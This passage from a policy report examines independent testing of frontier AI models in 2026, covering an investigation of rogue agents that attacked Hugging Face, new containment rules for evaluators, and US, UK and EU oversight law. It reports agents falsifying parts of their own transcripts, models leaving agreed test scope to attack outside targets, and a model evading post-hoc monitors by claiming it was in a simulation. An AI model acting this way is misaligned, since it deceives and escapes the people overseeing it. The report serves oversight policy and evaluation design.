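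OpenAI set the investigation's period and questions. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's response and planned fixes. Readers therefore got an independent account of the agents' behaviour but no independent view of whether OpenAI had been careless or had since done enough. OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims.

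OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They used roughly $400,000 of free model credits. They also admitted that they worried a tough investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this worry had affected some judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions.

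To its credit, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they had raised questions about the data, and the second time it supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts. The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those examined, though only on a small scale. An investigator who relies on an agent's own record of its actions may need a second record that the agent can't access.

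METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder lists what it thinks these would need, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The OpenAI investigation had only part of this. The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR go further. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident. METR is a sensible choice, though it lists AISI among its partners.

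### New rules for testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Internal testing resumed after a brief halt. External testing of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August, after a pause that Reuters said lasted "several weeks".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards:

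- Run the test in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- First have the model under test try to break out, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State what is in and out of scope, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
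- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. The incidents are good reason to check that tasks can be solved, because blocked or broken tasks contributed to those at AISI, Irregular and OpenAI.

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review was also to cover what OpenAI expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. OpenAI promised to consult national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers. The announcement listed subjects for future rules but set no standard for testing partners to meet.

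AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber ranges, along with checks that the intended solution works. Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation, expanded manual review of the models' actions and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck each evaluation for overlaps with real names before running it. Woodward pointed out that Irregular gave no dates, named no one responsible for the changes and gave no criteria by which an outsider could verify them.

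### What the controls cost

Turning off internet access makes a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some scenarios are pointless without it, because attackers look things up and download tools. The restriction matters most when a model fails, since the model might have succeeded with a connection. The two Astra models succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range in November without internet access, which makes their result more impressive.

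Each compromise has a weakness. An evaluator can limit the model to approved sites, but ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that an overly permissive list let Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fetch benchmark answers from GitHub. An evaluator can also simulate the internet, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra, but the model may infer that its surroundings are fake.

Clear instructions take little effort to write and seem to work. In AISI's simulations, Astra's attacks on outside targets almost disappeared once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. But an evaluator who always states the limits explicitly doesn't learn what the model does when a user forgets to. Evaluators should test that separately, preferably in an environment with no real targets.

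Read strictly, Anthropic's rule on solvability would exclude some of the most informative hacking tests. Some challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber depend on finding an undiscovered flaw in a real product, and nobody can confirm in advance that one exists. Evaluators could keep these challenges by giving the model an acceptable way to report that it has found nothing, but this would not help with a model that keeps trying to finish the task anyway.

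Live monitoring has to distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones, and Irregular says existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity in a hacking test. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1% of runs and a real breach occurred in 1 run in 10,000, it would stop about 100 harmless runs for every real breach. Longer runs give the monitor more chances to make a mistake, so the evaluator would lose more data on the hardest tasks. If the evaluator counted those runs as failures, the model would look weaker than it is.

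A model's claims can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the original incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, which led them to treat the incident as having no real stakes.

These precautions take time that evaluators often don't have. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model. It can check names and network settings beforehand, but the break-out exercise requires the new model, so it can't begin until the developer grants access. If the exercise took a day, it would use a third to half of the available time. Unless developers grant access earlier, precautions like this will leave less time for the rest of the testing.

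The harm to evaluators' independence is harder to measure. Under Anthropic's rules, an evaluator that wants internet access for an unreleased model must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. This gives Anthropic a say in how realistic the test is, and a less realistic test is more likely to make its model look safe. Evaluators are in a weak position to object. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

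Developers do have a legitimate interest here, because they are handing over an unreleased model without its usual protections, and two respected evaluators failed to contain such models. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses. Theft of a key to an unreleased model with its filters off would have been much more serious.

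None of this shows that developers would run the tests more safely. The most elaborate attack of the year came from OpenAI's own testing, and Anthropic had missed the open connection at Irregular for months. Anthropic's default of no internet access is sensible, as is applying the same rules to its own staff. An evaluator could limit the damage to its independence by reporting which test conditions it requested and which the developer refused. Readers could then tell whether a model failed under realistic conditions or never had a realistic chance to succeed.

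## Who decides whether and when outsiders test a model?

In the United States, the developer decides whether and when outsiders test a model. It usually schedules these tests for the last days before public release, when its own staff may already have been using the model for some time. Government testers also depend on the developer's goodwill, and in September 2026 Britain's testers found that they depended on the White House too. Laws are starting to require outside checks, but mostly of a company's procedures, and few require outsiders to test what a model can do.

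### How many days evaluators get

Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for disclosing the conditions of a test and any conflicts of interest. It says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR found a disclosure in which SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four days.

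Other evaluators have also had little time. Apollo had three days with the same model, Irregular usually gets two or three, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects the problem to get worse.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power, which he says lets them almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Besides the cost of delaying a product, the companies have another reason to test late, which is that evaluators can then test the final version that customers will use. ARC in 2023 never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released.

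### Testing before internal use

A test just before release can come in time to stop customers from misusing a model, but it comes late for risks that begin with internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks outsiders should test models during training instead. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. He argued that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm in training or in the developer's internal tests. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for his claim about internal tests.

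IFP, a Washington think tank, gives another reason to examine internal models. If one company automates its research and pulls ahead, the gap between the models it uses and those it sells could grow, increasing its advantage in areas such as hacking. IFP calls this risk speculative. A pre-release test would be a poor way to detect it, because the company could postpone the test by postponing the release.

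There are serious practical objections to testing during training:

- The result may soon be out of date, as AISI's Cooling Tower result for Claude Mythos Preview was within a month.
- An unfinished model may not yet have learned to use tools well, so a low score could be falsely reassuring.
- More people would have access to a company's most secret models, which would make theft more likely.
- The test itself could go wrong. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

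The first two objections support repeated testing more than waiting until release. A developer could let outsiders run a short set of automated tests at intervals during training, and a fuller evaluation before staff start using the model widely. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and that review would be an obvious time for an outside test. The containment problem is harder, but developers already face it when they test these models themselves.

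METR's Frontier Risk Report instead assessed whole companies, regardless of which models they were about to release. Regular assessments of this kind would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model. The assessors could also examine how the company monitors its AI agents and what it lets them do, which matters as much as the model's ability when the model is used inside the company.

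Company-wide assessments are slow, however. METR's reviews of Anthropic's two risk reports each appeared about three months after the report they covered. If a model's hacking time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by more than half in three months and by a factor of about 2.4 in six. A company could also start using a much stronger model the day after an assessment ended. Periodic assessment would work better if a large jump in an internal model's capability also triggered a new review, although someone would have to define "large" and the developer would have to report the jump.

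### How Britain lost access and regained it

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without having given AISI the model to test. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

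AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. British officials had suggested to the *Financial Times* that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist. But AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1, so the two companies were treating British testers differently at that point.

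ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

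There is some sense in this, because a model that can find flaws in widely used software gives defenders a reason to start patching before more people can use it. But the American government could have tested the models alongside AISI, whose staff are used to handling unreleased models, and British systems run much of the same software. If a review delays AISI's testing until after release, the evaluator with the best record of breaking developers' hacking safeguards is also absent when a fix would be most useful.

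In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a *Telegraph* report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

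AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before OpenAI released it, which is stronger evidence that access had returned, at least to OpenAI's models. Narayan was confident about access to the latest generation, but told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. A voluntary agreement would not prevent access from being lost again.

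### The American testing centre

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISSI, the American institute, has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Its position within the government has become uncertain. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

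Kratsios and Cairncross had already been helping to manage the centre for about six months, at the invitation of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Cairncross's office also reportedly asked companies to keep their models from AISI. If both reports are right, the same office would oversee senior American testers and influence when foreign ones could begin.

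ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently arranged for CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

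The centre's decision to stop publishing its research may matter more than who it reports to, because outsiders would have some chance of noticing political interference if they could see its methods and results. In August Congress began asking why it had stopped. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

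IFP proposes raising the centre's budget from $10 million to at least $84 million a year, roughly level with AISI's, and letting it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. The money would help with computing and staff, but no company would have to hand over a model as a result.

The White House may recommend a larger role for government. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, Trump set up the task force in October under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what role the federal government should play. The report should appear around the start of February 2027. On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which can reveal harm that tests missed, but only after it has happened.

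### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but they can do this themselves. NPR reported that the Act only recommends outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test them for serious risks, including cyber-offence and loss of control, in addition to running their own tests.

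The Code allows two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also proceed without one if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not find qualified evaluators. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

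The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, since repeating every test would waste evaluators' limited time. A developer would struggle to invoke it for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at hacking than its predecessor. The other exception is more worrying because there are few qualified evaluators and each new release adds to the demand for them. Signing the Code is also voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

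The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An outside evaluator therefore can't stop a release in Europe, but its findings could give the Commission grounds to do so.

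### State laws and the White House accord

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to report incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure and incident-reporting rules and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

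A text published by the New York State Senate has the same arrangement, and requires a large developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. A developer that promised outside testing in its framework would therefore be legally bound to carry it out, which also gives developers a reason to promise less.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring, from 2028, an annual independent audit of whether a developer has complied with its own safeguards. Illinois is the first state to require this. Broadband Breakfast reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the law. A bill published by the New York State Senate would also add third-party verification of compliance. The developer would hire the verifier, which could not be an affiliate.

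This kind of audit could catch a company that skipped promised tests or ignored its own release procedure. That would fill a gap left by OpenAI's first embedded assessments. But a company with a weak framework could pass every year without an outsider running any of its models.

In its 2025 draft, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 draft of another California bill, AB 1405, would have set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest. It dealt with who could carry out an audit, and did not require developers to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities. Neither bill was among the state laws that Broadband Breakfast described in November.

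Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. They also promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

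### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The text, US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets duties that rise with a developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report with each new model, including how far it used third parties to assess the model.
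- A large developer must also publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year whether it followed the framework. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation".

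The auditor would check whether the company followed its rules, while the verifier would judge whether the rules and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would cover internal use and would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not redact the government's copy. Each report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access.

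These provisions would address several weaknesses in current arrangements. The verifier would have a right to see unredacted records, and to access personnel and systems when it reasonably needed to. OpenAI, by contrast, limits whom Apollo can interview freely. A developer also could not withdraw unnoticed, whereas companies could do so from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

Developers would still hire their own auditors and verifiers. The bill bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict and help offset their wish to keep a client, but it might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing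 every weakness they could think of.

The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is a bigger problem. Under it, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A verifier would therefore need to estimate the model's benefits, which tests of hacking or research ability don't measure. A developer could also defend a greater danger by predicting greater benefits.

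Under the July version, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

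This process suits hacking better than self-improvement. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These harms are far smaller than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Faster AI research is not on this list, so a verifier who found that a company's progress had sped up fivefold would need to show that this made one of the listed harms foreseeable.

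The bill also doesn't generally require an outsider to test each model before release. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses a third party to assess whether its models will exceed risk thresholds, but the bill doesn't specify how much time or what model access the third party gets. Later regulations could specify those details.

Even after a quick vote, the largest companies could have until mid-2028 to hire a verifier. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, they would finish at the end of June. The companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence.

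### What each measure could stop

Two other federal proposals would have the government itself test AI systems before release. A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require testing of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

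| Measure | Status | Capability test, audit or disclosure | Can an adverse finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; signing the Code is voluntary | Capability test by the developer; signatories also need an outside test, with exceptions | Yes, if the Commission orders it |
| California SB 53 | Law | Disclosure | No direct power to stop one |
| California SB 813 | 2025 draft | Voluntary certification | No; the developer would lose legal protection |
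| California AB 1405 | 2025 draft | Registration of auditors | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Disclosure | No direct power to stop one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Annual audit of procedures | The annual audit is not tied to a release |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Outside review of safety practices | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | Disclosure and annual audit; for the largest developers, an outside assessment of safeguards | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
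| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Government capability test | Release would have to wait for the test |
| National AI Charter Act | Proposed framework | Government test of high-risk systems | Inspectors could order an emergency shutdown |

Where a release can be stopped, a government official makes the decision, not the evaluator. This is sensible, because a small nonprofit shouldn't have to decide alone whether a product used by millions goes on sale, and nobody could appeal its decision. But the official needs enough technical staff to judge the evidence quickly. Given CAISI's budget and vacant leadership, the American government doesn't seem ready to do that.

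### The dispute in Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. OpenAI backed the bill's third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The main dispute was about the bill's effect on state laws. The July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said this provision was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

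On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised bill that would let more protective state laws remain in force. It would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, apparently without waiting for an imminent catastrophe. The power to order corrections could matter most to evaluators, because many of their findings concern weaknesses that a company should fix before anyone is in immediate danger. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had not yet released the full text.

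Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will have to start again. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a policy news service, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats might prefer to seek stronger safeguards next year rather than accept concessions negotiated in the current Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear and that states might move faster.

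At a panel on 1 December, speakers agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes a broad federal override of state laws but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

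Testing for dangerous hacking or self-improvement capability fits that description well, because a model released in California is available in Utah the same day, and few states could afford to build a body like AISI. But if Congress passes nothing, the first independent audits of frontier developers under an American law will be those in Illinois in 2028.
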